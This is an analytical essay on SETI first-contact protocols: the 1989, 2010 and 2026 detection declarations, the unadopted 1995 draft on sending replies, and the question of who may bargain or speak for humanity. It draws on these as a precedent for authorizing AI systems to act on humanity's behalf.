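# First contact protocols as precedents for authorizing AI to bargain for humanity

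## What it means to commit humanity

First contact protocols are rules that astronomers have written in case someone detects an extraterrestrial civilization. They cover how to check a signal, how to announce it and whether to answer it. Whether to answer is a question about authority more than about astronomy. A similar question arises in AI governance: if an advanced AI system could bargain on behalf of everyone, who could give it the right to do so? Few published works connect the two subjects, so most of what the protocols imply for AI has to be inferred, starting from what people have worked out about speaking for Earth.

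Suppose a radio telescope picks up a signal from a planet fifty light-years away, and other observatories confirm it. In its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), or the Declaration, the International Academy of Astronautics says that the discoverers should tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. It also says that nobody should reply until international consultations have ended. The academy is a non-governmental body of space experts, and its press release on the new text called replying a decision that "belongs to all of humanity" (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026).

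But humanity has no institution through which to make that decision. The Declaration leaves the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement that nobody has yet concluded, and in the meantime anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can answer. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, lists "self-appointed attempts to transmit a reply on behalf of humanity" among the things that could follow a detection. Garrett chairs the academy's SETI committee and led the work on the 2026 text, so this concern comes from an insider. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, says more bluntly that the world lacks the political machinery to decide such things for everyone and that the existing guidelines are voluntary and unenforceable.

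The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb encountered a small example of this gap. In 2025 astronomers spotted 3I/ATLAS, an object from outside the solar system. Most observers thought it was a comet, but Loeb raised the possibility that somebody had built it. He told Taylor (2026), in *'We're not prepared!'*, that he had asked the United Nations for a committee on how to respond to interstellar objects, and was told that maybe the International Astronomical Union, the astronomers' professional body, needed to do that.

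### SETI and METI

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, is the attempt to find other civilizations through technosignatures, observable traces of technology such as a narrow-band radio signal, laser light, excess heat from enormous energy use, or an artifact. SETI researchers search for these traces but do not send signals of their own. The first experiment took place in 1960, and Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected past contacts with technological species*, counts more than 200 searches since then, with no confirmed detection.

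METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), sometimes called active SETI, means sending deliberate messages before anybody has detected a civilization to receive them. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, date the first transmission, aimed at Venus, to 1962 and find no current policy that guides or limits such messages. A footnote to the Declaration puts METI outside its scope. METI draws stronger objections than SETI because, as Wright, Haramia and Swiney observe in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022), its purpose is to make discovery mutual. Opponents fear attracting a hostile species. Supporters answer that television and other broadcasts have already revealed our presence, and that contact might bring enormous benefits. A reply to a confirmed signal is not METI in this sense, but it also requires somebody to decide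 to transmit.

### Four acts

The Declaration requires consultations to decide whether to respond and what to say, but it treats all responses alike. A transmission can do at least four different things, which call for different amounts of authority.

A transmission can reveal that we exist. NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, does this as a by-product of its ordinary work. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, examined twenty years of its logs and found that its beams had covered about 15 percent of the sky. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) estimated that a listener with instruments no better than ours could detect the network's strongest transmissions from 65 light-years away, planetary radar from 12,000 and mobile-phone networks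 from 4. The radar and spacecraft signals have not traveled that far yet, because the transmitters are too new. The engineers needed only the authority to run a spacecraft, which they had. One might still want to regulate the side effect, as governments regulate others, without supposing that the engineers were speaking for humanity.

A message can describe humanity without committing it to anything. Carl Sagan, Frank Drake and Linda Salzman Sagan designed the plaques on the Pioneer spacecraft launched in 1972 and 1973. The work took three weeks, according to *SETI and Democracy* (Hatfield and Trueblood, 2020). The plaques show a man, a woman and a map of the Sun's location. Other people can object that this description leaves them out or gets them wrong, but it does not oblige them to do anything.

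Making an offer on humanity's behalf commits humanity, or at least begins to. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) proposes broadcasting an invitation to any extraterrestrials who may be quietly watching Earth. An invitation is about the mildest offer there is, but it still leaves the next move to the recipients, and if they accept, someone has to show up. The paper proposes passing the matter to the United Nations at that point, under the SETI rules, and raises the concern that an open answer from the extraterrestrials would set off "a cacophony of responses" from states and private groups. One party would therefore issue the invitation and others would have to honor it, although whoever makes an offer ought to be able to deliver on it.

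Nobody is known to have made a binding commitment to another civilization, so the example has to be an invented one. Imagine a message promising that Earth will never send a probe to a certain star. To keep that promise the sender would need control over every state and company able to build a probe, including those of the year 2500. A binding commitment takes options away from people who may have wanted them. (Whether the other side would have reason to believe it, which is what makes a commitment credible, is a further problem.)

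Distance makes offers and commitments stranger than they are on Earth. Vidal and colleagues note that a reply from a target *x* light-years away takes at least 2*x* years. If an offer leaves in 2027 for a planet fifty light-years away, it arrives in 2077, and an immediate acceptance reaches Earth in 2127, when it is received by people who never made the offer. Permission to transmit is therefore dangerously vague. A committee allowed to send a greeting is not thereby allowed to propose a trade, even though both messages take the same equipment and effort to send.

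### Acting for somebody else

The terms for delegated bargaining come from ordinary life, such as when a cyclist hit by a van hires a lawyer to deal with the driver's insurer. The cyclist is the principal, the person for whom someone else acts, and the lawyer is the delegate. The cyclist's instructions are the mandate: discuss the injury and lost wages, accept nothing under $20,000, and finish by the end of March. The lawyer can accept an offer of $25,000 in February on the spot, but can only take an offer of $15,000 back to the cyclist. If the cyclist decides that $15,000 now is better than waiting a year, that later approval is called ratification, and without it there is no deal. States have a similar practice, in which a document called full powers names the person who may represent the state in treaty negotiations.

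The story depends on the cyclist having existed before hiring the lawyer and being able to instruct the lawyer or fire them at any time, but humanity has never instructed anyone.

Suppose the lawyer accepts the $15,000 without asking the cyclist. The insurer sees a letterhead and a signature but not the cyclist's instructions. The lawyer appears to have authority but does not. Courts sometimes hold a client to such a deal, typically when the client's own conduct gave the other side reason to rely on the lawyer.

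A civilization that received a radio signal from Earth would be much worse placed than the insurer, because it probably could not tell whether the United Nations, a company, or a single astronomer had sent it. Even an official message can mislead. The Voyager records of 1977 carried a greeting from US President Jimmy Carter, along with music and images chosen by a six-person committee. A finder could hardly work out that Carter governed one country among many and that the committee answered to that country's space agency. Humanity could fairly protest that it had done nothing to create the wrong impression. That might be a good defense in court, but it would not call back the signal, and the recipients might already have acted on it.

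Legal authority also differs from legitimacy, the standing that gives people affected by a decision reason to accept that whoever made it had the right to do so. Hatfield and Trueblood put great weight on whether the public *sees* a process as legitimate. Perception matters because people who reject a decision will try to reverse it, and it is the part of legitimacy that a poll can measure. But the public may accept a representative who has no right to decide for it.

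### Grounds for a claim to act for humanity

Consent is the obvious place to begin, because people have little ground to complain about a commitment they accepted. Vidal and colleagues consider it a fundamental objection to METI that the senders lack the consent of most of the people the message represents. Nobody can get individual agreement from eight billion people, so in practice "consent" means a vote. Hatfield and Trueblood think a planet-wide vote would be hard but not absurd, given that more than 614 million people voted in India's 2019 general election. They have doubts for other reasons. Elites tend to set the question, and it is not clear that a world public exists, in the sense of a group whose majority may decide for its minority. If a vote goes 60 to 40, two-fifths of the voters have not consented to the outcome. Within a country, they usually put up with it because they accept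 the body that called the vote, but the world has no such body.

Representation requires less, only a link between the person who acts and the people they act for. Election is one such link, but Hatfield and Trueblood, following the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, point out that a king or an ambassador can also represent a nation. That makes the United Nations a natural candidate, though its member governments differ enormously in how accountable they are to their own citizens. Crawford calls it the closest thing to a suitable institution but does not trust it as it now stands, citing its record on pandemics, climate change and war. Crawford proposes much stronger global government, but for other reasons as well, conceding that nobody will rebuild world politics just in case aliens are detected.

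The early message-writers mostly relied on expertise to justify speaking for humanity, and deferring to experts is popular. In 2019, Hatfield and Trueblood commissioned a poll asking 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom who should determine humanity's response to an unambiguous message. Astronomy's *How COVID-19 is preparing humanity for first contact* reports that 39 percent chose a team of scientists, 15 percent elected representatives and 11 percent a planet-wide referendum. Hatfield and Trueblood themselves argue that experts should handle questions with clear answers, while questions of judgment and trade-off belong more to politics. Astronomers are qualified to judge whether a signal is artificial, but their views on how much risk to accept on behalf of future generations are worth about as much as anyone else's. Hatfield and Trueblood nevertheless recommend that a team of scientists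 nominated by different jurisdictions drive the decision, with wide public consultation, which seems somewhat at odds with their argument.

Legal appointment is valuable because outsiders can check it, but nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. NASA chose the Voyager committee and vetoed some of its selections, which settled who could put a record on a NASA spacecraft but not who could speak for a country such as Brazil. The astronomers' academy is in no better position. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the academy's original 1989 text as a voluntary framework and lists procedures for international consultation about a reply as work still to be done.

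Some people would claim a right to act without being appointed, on the strength of good results. A neighbor who breaks down a door to put out a fire is trespassing, but the owner is grateful. Vidal and colleagues report a similar argument for METI from Douglas Vakoch, that other civilizations may be waiting for us to make explicit contact, in which case somebody has to go first and everyone may gain. Vakoch may be right, but nobody can verify the good results when deciding whether to send a message, and a sender who guesses wrong harms people who had no part in the decision.

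The neighbor's better argument is that nobody else was there. For the same reason, a ship's captain may make a deal with a salvage tug without waiting for the owners. This argument works when delay would do more harm than a poor decision and no one with a better claim to decide can act in time. A signal from fifty light-years away meets neither condition, because an exchange of messages takes a century and, as Garrett points out, any adequately equipped facility could receive a sufficiently strong signal. An object maneuvering inside the solar system would be different, so Loeb's request for a protocol looks sensible whatever 3I/ATLAS was. An emergency is a weaker excuse for people who could have agreed on a procedure beforehand and didn't.

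It may be that none of these grounds holds at present, and not everyone sees that as a problem. A short post in The New Atlantis argued that international consultation has no "framework of authority" to bring it to a legitimate and enforceable conclusion, and that this is probably for the best, given how existing global institutions behave. Its answer to the question of who speaks for Earth was, so far, "nobody, thank goodness." This view has some merit, because if nobody has the authority to commit humanity, nobody can validly sign away its interests. But this only protects against commitments, and a person with a transmitter can still reveal, describe or offer whatever they like.

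The grounds that depend on someone's agreement do not apply to future people. Vidal and colleagues observe that a message may matter only hundreds or thousands of years from now, when its senders can no longer take responsibility for it. The people alive then cannot vote today, and they cannot dismiss a delegate who died centuries earlier. Others can look after their interests, as a trustee does for a small child, but a trustee acts without the child's consent, which is partly why the law imposes duties on trustees. If the act is irreversible, a refusal to ratify it would also come too late.

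### Five questions for every case

Treaty bodies, space agencies and hobbyists all claim to act for humanity, and AI systems may one day do so too. The same five questions apply to all these claims, and the Pioneer plaques are a convenient test case.

1. **Who acted?** Three people designed the plaques, and NASA launched them.
2. **By what authority?** NASA had authority over its own spacecraft. Nobody had delegated to it, or to the designers, any power to speak for the rest of the world.
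3. **Within what limits?** NASA had some oversight of the designers. The plaques gave information; they offered nothing and promised nothing.
4. **Could anyone undo the act?** No. The spacecraft are on their way out of the solar system, although the chance that anybody will find them is tiny.
5. **Who could have stopped it?** NASA could have, or the US government above it, until the moment of launch. The people of every other country, whom the plaques also claim to depict, had no say at any point.

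## The declaration on detecting a signal, 1989 to 2026

The Declaration is the SETI community's main attempt to keep whoever detects a signal from replying on humanity's behalf. The academy has issued versions in 1989, 2010 and 2026, each time asking for restraint from people it has no power to punish. Most of the text covers what should happen before anyone considers a reply, and those steps affect how well the rule about replies can work.

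### From an odd signal to an announcement

The person who finds the signal may never have read the rules. In Cooper's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (2026), Garrett predicts that the discoverer will be someone who notices an anomaly in the data while looking for something else. For example, an astronomer surveying distant galaxies might pick up a narrow-band radio signal that no known object should produce.

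Under the 2026 text of the International Academy of Astronautics, the astronomer's first job is to verify the signal. Other investigators should help, ideally at several facilities that belong to different organizations and use different instruments, so that a fault in one receiver cannot mislead everyone. The drafters warn that this could take a long time and be inconclusive. The astronomer has no obligation to tell the public until the signal is verified, but may need to say something if rumors get out, which they probably will. Garrett reminded Cooper that news of the first gravitational-wave detection leaked before publication, and that BLC-1, a candidate signal that turned out to be interference from Earth, appeared in *The Guardian* before *Nature*.

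The investigators involved have to agree, and the discoverers judge whether the evidence is certain enough, with no outside body certifying the detection. The discoverers should then promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General (the 1989 drafters took this last step from space law), and they get the chance to make the first announcement. A peer-reviewed report should give the data, the analysis and anything the signal turns out to contain. Copies go to bodies including the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, and COPUOS, the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) also listed the discoverer's own national authorities as a recipient, but both later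 versions leave them out.

The data and the analysis code should go into at least two archives in different parts of the world, and observatories should keep watching the source. If it is a radio source, astronomers should also seek an international agreement to protect its frequency, since ordinary transmissions from Earth could drown it out. A standing sub-committee of scientists, lawyers, ethicists and communication experts advises on what the discovery means, but its remit does not include negotiating with whoever produced the signal.

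The Declaration applies only above the Kármán line, 100 kilometers up. According to Cooper, the committee argued about including UFO reports from inside the atmosphere, which Avi Loeb and others favored, and Garrett decided against it. The Declaration would cover a probe crossing the solar system. If an object like 3I/ATLAS turned out to be artificial, the Declaration would now govern how astronomers announce it, but not whether anyone may approach it.

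Each of these steps spreads the information a person would need to reply. Other observatories need a signal's frequency and position in the sky to confirm it, and after the announcement everybody knows both. *SETI vs METI Dispute* (Cowing, 2017) quotes Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, as saying that nobody can enforce consultation once the news is out. The openness is still worth having because it lets other scientists catch mistakes, but it means the academy can only try to persuade people not to reply.

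### The reply clause in three versions

The academy has worded that request differently each time.

| | 1989 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should hold back | Anyone | Signatories | Anyone |
| After what | A signal or other evidence | A confirmed signal | A confirmed detection of any kind |
| Until when | International consultations "have taken place" | The signatory has sought "guidance and consent" from a body such as the United Nations | Consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies have an outcome |
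| Procedure | A future agreement | None | A future agreement |

The 1989 rule is broad, but it only requires senders to wait until consultations have taken place. Someone who heard nothing but objections there could still transmit the next day without breaching the text.

The 2010 version, which appears in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, is the only one that calls for consent. This makes it the closest to ordinary delegation, in which a principal can refuse. It also has the firmest wording, since signatories "will not respond" without first seeking consent. But they promise only to *seek* consent, not to obtain it. The drafters presumably expected signatories to stay silent if refused, but they did not write that down. People who never signed had promised nothing. The drafters also dropped the 1989 plan for a separate agreement on procedure, so a signatory would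 have had to work out alone how to ask the United Nations for permission to reply.

Under the 2026 text, senders have to wait for the consultations to produce a result, and the consultations should cover what a reply would say as well as whether to send one. The word "consent" is gone, though, and "should" has replaced "will". Practitioners "should cooperate" with the consultations, but the academy gives nobody the job of convening them and sets no deadline. If governments never start talking, or talk for forty years, an astronomer who follows the text stays silent throughout. This default is defensible because a later generation could still reply but could not recall a message already sent, though it gives something like a veto to any government that can keep delaying the consultations.

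The drafters argued over this clause more than most. Garrett and colleagues recount that the October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 text, and that the drafters offered a less stringent alternative for discussion in August 2025. The version they settled on in September went into the final Declaration unchanged.

People who describe the rule tend to make it stronger than it is. The academy's press release presents the idea that a reply "belongs to all of humanity" as a principle reaffirmed from 1989, but neither the 1989 clause nor the current one contains it. Beijing Daily's *地外文明准则更新 “不要回答”仍是铁律* (2026) calls "do not answer" an iron law in its headline, and its summary of the clause says the academy strictly forbids any response. Even Crawford, who considers the whole document unenforceable, writes that its principles "require" a report to the Secretary-General, although the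 text says "should". The exaggeration may do some good, since a norm works better when people think it is firm. But a government that took the rule for a guarantee would be putting too much trust in the academy's name.

The word "confirmed" causes a different problem. In 1989 the rule covered a response to any signal or other evidence. The 2026 clause applies only after a confirmed detection, and the footnote that puts METI outside the Declaration defines METI as messaging in advance of a confirmed signal. Read literally, the Declaration does not cover somebody who beams a message at the source of our astronomer's signal during the weeks or months when other observatories are still checking it. The temptation to do so might be greatest then, with the coordinates circulating and rumors in the press. The gap is probably unintentional, and a practitioner acting in good faith would not exploit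 it.

Vakoch does not object to the footnote. He told Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, that the United Nations and other international bodies have so far refused to make the subject a priority, and that only a confirmed detection will get their attention. At that point a globally representative assembly could decide how to respond. Until then, he thinks, experts should keep trying to make first contact. He may well be right about the United Nations, but if one of those attempts succeeded, the assembly would meet too late to choose the opening words. According to *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, a successful search leaves open who will speak, whereas people who send a successful message have already taken that role.

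### Why nobody signs it

The 1989 text was an agreement among named parties. The academy kept the document and was supposed to send every party an updated list of the others each year. The 2010 version also had signatories. The SETI League (2010), a membership group of amateur and professional searchers, announced that it was the first. Its trustees had voted by email two days after the academy's SETI group adopted the text. The League also noted in the announcement that the provisions did not bind scientists or their organizations.

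During the latest revision, people asked whether organizations should formally endorse the Declaration. The drafters decided against signatures. Garrett and colleagues explain that they wanted the protocols to be the collective responsibility of the international SETI community, a statement of best practice that the community endorses as a whole.

There is a good case for this change. If Garrett is right about who will make the discovery, that person would never have been on a list of signatories, and under the 2010 wording could have used that as an excuse. The 2026 wording removes the excuse, but nobody has promised to follow it. A signature on a non-binding document is still a public commitment by a particular observatory, and an outsider can check it and complain when the observatory breaks it. The 2026 preamble refers to "our commitment", but there is no record of who "we" are beyond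 the academy itself. That seems a real loss for a body that hopes to influence people through their reputations.

### Thirty responses and a vote

The academy states in its press release that the revision "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners". Roughly that many people received an invitation to comment.

The work took about four years. In 2022 the committee set up a task group of Garrett, the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, the space lawyer Leslie Tennen and the science-communication researcher Carol Oliver. They presented a preliminary report in 2023 and a full draft in October 2024. In spring 2025 they asked SETI committee members to rate each principle from 1 to 10 and add comments. About 15 percent responded, and the task group used ChatGPT to help organize and summarize the responses.

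The August 2025 round was wider, with invitations sent to the committee, about 215 other researchers on a community mailing list, an early-career network of about 120 people, a research group at the University of St Andrews that studies what should follow a detection, and about 25 experts in space law. More than 350 people were invited in all, some of them through several lists. They had three weeks to respond, and 30 filled in the main form. Of the 27 who gave an overall rating, about twenty (more than 70 percent) chose 8 or higher.

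The committee then voted on the text between December 2025 and January 2026. The task group's plan required only a simple majority. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports "a very high approval rate among voters" but does not give the turnout. The academy's trustees adopted the text, which is dated June 1, 2026. Their approval changed the principles' formal owner from the SETI committee, listed as the adopting body in the September 2025 draft, to the academy, which has that role in the final version.

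Given the low response, the academy can claim only that a few dozen interested specialists approved of the text and that hardly anyone objected strongly enough to stop it. The three hundred people who did not reply may have been content or busy. Everyone on the invitation lists belonged to the field or studied it professionally. Astronomers from other fields and the general public were mostly absent, though Garrett expects one of those astronomers to make the discovery.

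How much this matters depends on what the academy was trying to authorize. A group needs nobody's permission to declare that its own members should keep quiet. If the astronomers had voted to send a reply, they would have needed a mandate from the people they spoke for, and thirty survey forms would not have come close to providing one. Silence imposes much less on everyone else. Someone who expects enormous benefits from contact could object to the delay, but a delay is easy to undo, and the academy has already replaced its rules twice.

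The verification steps are easier still to justify, because they call for expertise. Garrett accepts that the specialists' authority stops about there. Once the discovery is made, he told Cooper, it becomes a question for society, and he does not think scientists are better placed than anyone else to answer it. In the same interview he said he had "no doubt" that the committee would decide against a reply. Both statements can be true, but there is some tension between them. If governments did hold consultations, the academy's sub-committee would be an obvious source of advice, and governments could easily adopt that advice as their decision, because no one else has prepared.

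Wright, Haramia and Swiney warn that people who act for a collective often present their own interests as the collective's, and they think we should be as careful about appeals to humanity as about appeals to the nation. They had governments in mind, but the warning also applies to the SETI committee. Nobody has shown that the committee wants something different from the rest of us, though its process included no way to check.

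### States that never agreed

Governments are not parties to the Declaration. Wisian and Traphagan (2020), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argued that merely detecting a signal carries a risk that comes entirely from other humans, because states might fight for exclusive access to it.

In *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, Wisian (2020), a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, argues that countries could come into conflict over the information in a message from another star. An older civilization could pass on technology that would let one country dominate the others, provided that nobody else had it. A great power might think it could keep the technology to itself, because exchanging messages with another star takes large installations and specialized staff, which perhaps a dozen sites worldwide have. Coalition forces identified far more targets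 than that in Iraq during the Gulf Wars, so a state could keep its own channel open and shut down everyone else's. Its rivals would anticipate this, which could lead to espionage, proxy conflict or a war between superpowers.

On this view, the academy's rules would make no difference. Wisian and Traphagan wrote that when states think their vital interests are at stake, a protocol written by scientists is "unlikely to be of any concern at all". Wisian would like binding treaties, which he admits are unlikely, and SETI facilities where several countries share command and automatically receive all the data. The original paper also recommended guarding radio telescopes in a similar way to nuclear plants and biowarfare laboratories.

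Wright, a SETI astronomer, wrote his reply with Haramia, a philosopher, and Swiney, who was affiliated with NASA and Harvard Law School. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* lists nine conditions that a signal would have to meet before this scenario could begin. For example, it would have to come from one of the nearest stars, and be strong enough to carry a great deal of information but too weak for any except the largest telescopes to pick up. The science in it would have to be new to us, yet simple enough to turn quickly into a decisive technology. A medieval scholar, for instance, could not have built a nuclear weapon even with a perfect translation of a textbook on the subject.

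Wright, Haramia and Swiney's best argument is that receiving a known signal doesn't require a large radio telescope. Such telescopes are expensive because they do many jobs. Anyone who knows a signal's frequency and direction can pick it up with a single narrow-band receiver and a dish that follows one part of the sky, and the dish usually doesn't need to be enormous. Wright, Haramia and Swiney estimate the cost at between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. Satellite operators already own many suitable dishes, so a state that bombed a dozen observatories would still not have the signal to itself.

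Distance also makes a monopoly harder to keep. An answer from even the nearest star would take over eight years, and most SETI targets are at least 200 light-years away. Rivals would have plenty of time to build whatever they lacked, or to steal it, as the early history of nuclear weapons suggests. Guarding the telescopes could even start the race that Wisian and Traphagan fear, because soldiers around an observatory would imply that it holds something worth taking. Wright, Haramia and Swiney instead recommend that states commit to open access, observatories publish raw data as soon as they can, and scientists explain to officials why a monopoly would not work.

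The reply is convincing on whether a monopoly is possible, but weaker on what frightened governments might do. Wright, Haramia and Swiney accept that a mistaken belief in a monopoly could be enough to start a conflict, and educating officials seems a weak defense against panic. They also allow that in a few fields, such as fusion power and advanced AI, we may already know enough to profit from a hint. Neither side thinks the Declaration would restrain a determined state. Wright, Haramia and Swiney think the protection comes from the futility of secrecy, and secrecy would be futile even without the Declaration.

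Open access also doesn't settle who answers. Even if fifty countries recorded the same signal, the first to transmit would choose humanity's opening words. The long delay that makes a monopoly useless doesn't prevent this, because sending a message takes minutes. Wright, Haramia and Swiney consider it quite plausible that a government would care more about prestige than technology, and such a government might very much want to be first.

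Denning, one of the drafters, worries about the whole practice of imagining such scenarios. Blue Marble Space and Lau (2026), in *What Happens After First Contact*, summarize a talk she gave in March 2026 as a case for slowing down. She argued that archaeologists learn to resist telling unconstrained stories about people they can never interview. SETI researchers have almost no data and face the same temptation, and the stories they tell in the meantime will shape how people interpret a real discovery. Something like this happened with the rule itself when the new Declaration came out. Beijing Daily reports that many Chinese internet users thought at once of the "do not answer" warning in the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, and the topic quickly began trending. Wisian and Traphagan's scenario also shares much of its plot with a novel, Carl Sagan's *Contact*. Denning's warning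 applies equally to hopeful stories about wise and generous aliens. If she is right, a pause before replying would be useful even if every government behaved perfectly, because people would need time to separate what they had found from what they had expected.

### Companies with antennas and AI

Garrett's paper of October 2026 extends the argument from states to corporations. Its argument depends on distinguishing a beacon, which shows only that a transmitter exists, from a signal with content that people can recover and use. Garrett accepts that nobody could easily monopolize a conversation with another civilization. Useful content would instead set off a race to decode and apply it, because many parties could receive it and the first to use it would have the advantage.

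Some large companies have the computing power, AI and signal-processing expertise for that, and a few also have networks of ground stations. A fragment of alien engineering relevant to energy, materials or computing might be worth a fortune. Unlike astronomers who follow the Declaration, a company would have no obligation to tell anyone what it had found. Garrett thinks earlier writers, who concentrated on states, largely missed this.

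The argument rests mainly on incentives, since nobody has had such a signal to exploit. The nearest thing to a trial is A Sign in Space, a project that transmitted a simulated alien message and invited the public to decode it. Thousands of people took part, and they extracted the signal within days but needed another year to uncover the image inside, a molecular diagram of amino acids. The organizers also took steps to prevent commercial interest in the released data. Garrett treats this as a hint that companies would not wait for a real signal, which is a plausible inference from limited evidence.

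AI could make the race more dangerous by making it faster. Machine-learning systems are already good at recognizing structure in unfamiliar radio signals, but Garrett points out that interpreting that structure is a separate problem. A system trained only on human languages and images may produce a fluent, consistent reading that is wrong. If astronomers published their data, others could correct the mistake, but a company working in secret might act on it and even send a reply based on the wrong reading.

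Privately funded searches can be open. Breakthrough Listen, one of the largest SETI programs, runs on philanthropic funding and routinely releases its data. But it chose that policy, and as Garrett writes, openness binds only those who choose to observe it. Even a company that accepted the Declaration could delay disclosure by verifying a candidate signal for as long as it liked, because the text imposes no duty to disclose before confirmation and lets the discoverers decide when they are sure enough.

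Crawford, who favors much stronger global institutions, suggests that researchers in the field prepare to join the wider debate about them so that they have something to contribute if a signal is detected. Garrett's proposal is more modest, and his paper offers questions for further guidance rather than new rules. He concedes that no protocol can compel everyone to be open, so the realistic goal is an open scientific record that people trust enough to check other claims against. Such a record would help outsiders expose a false decoding, but it could not stop a reply that had already been sent.

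## The draft rules for replying, and who would decide

The 1989 Declaration left the procedure for international consultations to a separate agreement, which members of the International Academy of Astronautics began writing in 1992. The academy's *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) has nine clauses on one page. Under the draft, governments would discuss a message in COPUOS, the UN's space committee, and the General Assembly would then decide whether to send it. The United Nations never adopted the draft.

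The committee had faced this question before, at its 1977 session in Vienna, when the chairman asked whether members could go on ignoring the possibility of contact and Indonesia proposed taking up the search for extraterrestrial civilizations. The United Nations' *Messages to Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1977), a background note by the secretariat, ended with questions about whether a body such as the UN should sponsor any message meant to represent mankind, and whether somebody should keep a register of messages, given how long a reply might take. The secretariat left the answers to the committee. By then the Secretary-General had recorded a greeting for the Voyager spacecraft "on behalf of the people of our planet", citing 147 member states that represented almost everyone on Earth. The greeting contained no promises, so little depended on whether this gave him enough authority.

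### The nine clauses

Michael Michaud, a US diplomat, led the drafting. In *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (Michaud 1997), he called the previous arrangement, under which individuals and their organizations decided for themselves, "a recipe for confusion". He and his colleagues expected the UN to rewrite their text and wanted to give it a starting point. It would be unfair to read the draft as finished law, but its gaps are informative because they tend to occur where the drafters would have had to say who could overrule whom.

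The first clause calls for international consultations without naming anyone to start them. The second places them in COPUOS and other governmental and non-governmental organizations, and opens them to "qualified, interested groups that can contribute constructively". Someone would have to decide which groups those are, and a committee of space officials might not consider a church that wanted to send a sermon, or a campaign against sending anything, constructive.

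Under the third clause, any interested state could take part in the consultations, even one outside COPUOS, which had only 61 members in 2000, about a third of the UN. The consultations should aim at recommendations that reflect a consensus.

Under clause four, the General Assembly "should consider making the decision" on whether to send a message and what it should contain, using the recommendations from COPUOS and other organizations. The word "consider" leaves the Assembly free to make no decision. The International Academy of Astronautics' *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*, the position paper that accompanied the draft, argues that sending a message is a policy question as well as a research project, so it belongs with policy bodies, of which the UN is the most universal. Each member state has one vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. People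 are therefore represented very unequally, since Tuvalu's vote counts for as much as India's.

Under the fifth clause, any message should then go out on behalf of all humankind, not individual states. Michaud gives the best defense of this idea in *Ten Decisions That Could Shake the World*, where he asks readers to imagine receiving a barrage of messages from Earth and having to decide whom to believe. Some senders want to exchange scientific information, some want to convert them to the true faith, and some announce that they intend to exterminate them. Michaud acknowledges that many voices might better represent humanity's diversity, and that some people think anyone with a transmitter should be free to use it.

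Whether humanity should send one agreed message or many may depend on what the message is for. If it only describes humanity, a collection of conflicting messages could be more honest than one text from which diplomats have removed every disagreement. But if one group offers an exchange and another withdraws the offer a week later, the recipients can't tell whether the offer still stands.

Under the sixth clause, the content of a reply should reflect "a careful concern for the broad interests and wellbeing of Humanity", and the public should be able to read it before transmission. Publishing a position in advance can hurt a negotiator, but a first greeting would contain little that needs to be kept secret. The publication rule is weak because the draft gives readers no way to object and sets no minimum period before transmission, so a government could publish the text one day and send it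 the next.

Because an exchange could take many years, clause seven calls for "consideration" of a long-term institution to manage it. Michaud later wrote that such a body would in effect be the foreign ministry of *Homo sapiens*, and that a dialogue would demand a continuity of purpose that human societies rarely achieve. If an answer to a 2027 message arrived in 2127, someone would need to know what the message had said and have the authority to respond. This clause is the closest the draft comes to creating a standing delegate for humanity, but it contains no mandate for one. It does not specify what the institution could offer, what it would have to bring back to the Assembly, or who could dismiss it.

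Under the eighth clause, no state should send a communication until "appropriate international consultations have taken place", and states should not cooperate with attempts that break the other principles. The clause does not mention a detection, so, unlike the 2026 Declaration, it covers both METI and replies. The position paper treats METI and replies as raising essentially the same question.

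But the draft's prohibition applies only to states, although the position paper's summary of the principles rules out messages from "individual States or groups". The rule would affect a company with its own dish only if the company needed a government's help. This gap was smaller in the 1990s than it is now. Michaud wrote in 1997 that few people had access to a transmitter able to reach another star.

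A worse problem with timing, which the draft shares with the 1989 rule, is that the prohibition ends once consultations have taken place, even if the Assembly has decided nothing. Suppose COPUOS discusses a signal for two years, fails to agree on a recommendation, and the Assembly never votes. A state that then transmitted would not break the prohibition, because it had waited for the consultations. Other governments could complain that it did not speak for all humankind, but that requirement applies only "if a decision is made" to send a message, and nobody would have made one. Deadlock is the most likely outcome of a discussion among nearly two hundred governments, and the draft does not settle what anyone may do after it.

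Under the last clause, states and UN bodies are to draw on the expertise of scientists and scholars. The committee of SETI specialists that wrote the text claimed quite a modest role for experts, who would advise governments but leave the decision to them.

### "On file for review"

The drafters foresaw most of what went wrong. Only member governments can put a subject before COPUOS, so a non-governmental academy needed at least one of them to raise the subject on its behalf. The position paper also predicted that UN bodies, which had more pressing matters, would give SETI little attention before a confirmed detection. A detection might be decades or centuries away, or never come, so it was fair to ask whether the subject deserved any effort.

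They proposed starting small, since a formal agreement was probably premature. The UN often first adopts a non-binding declaration of principles on a new subject, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had grown out of one. In the meantime, workshops, public debates and university seminars could build some consensus, and regular reports to COPUOS would keep governments informed.

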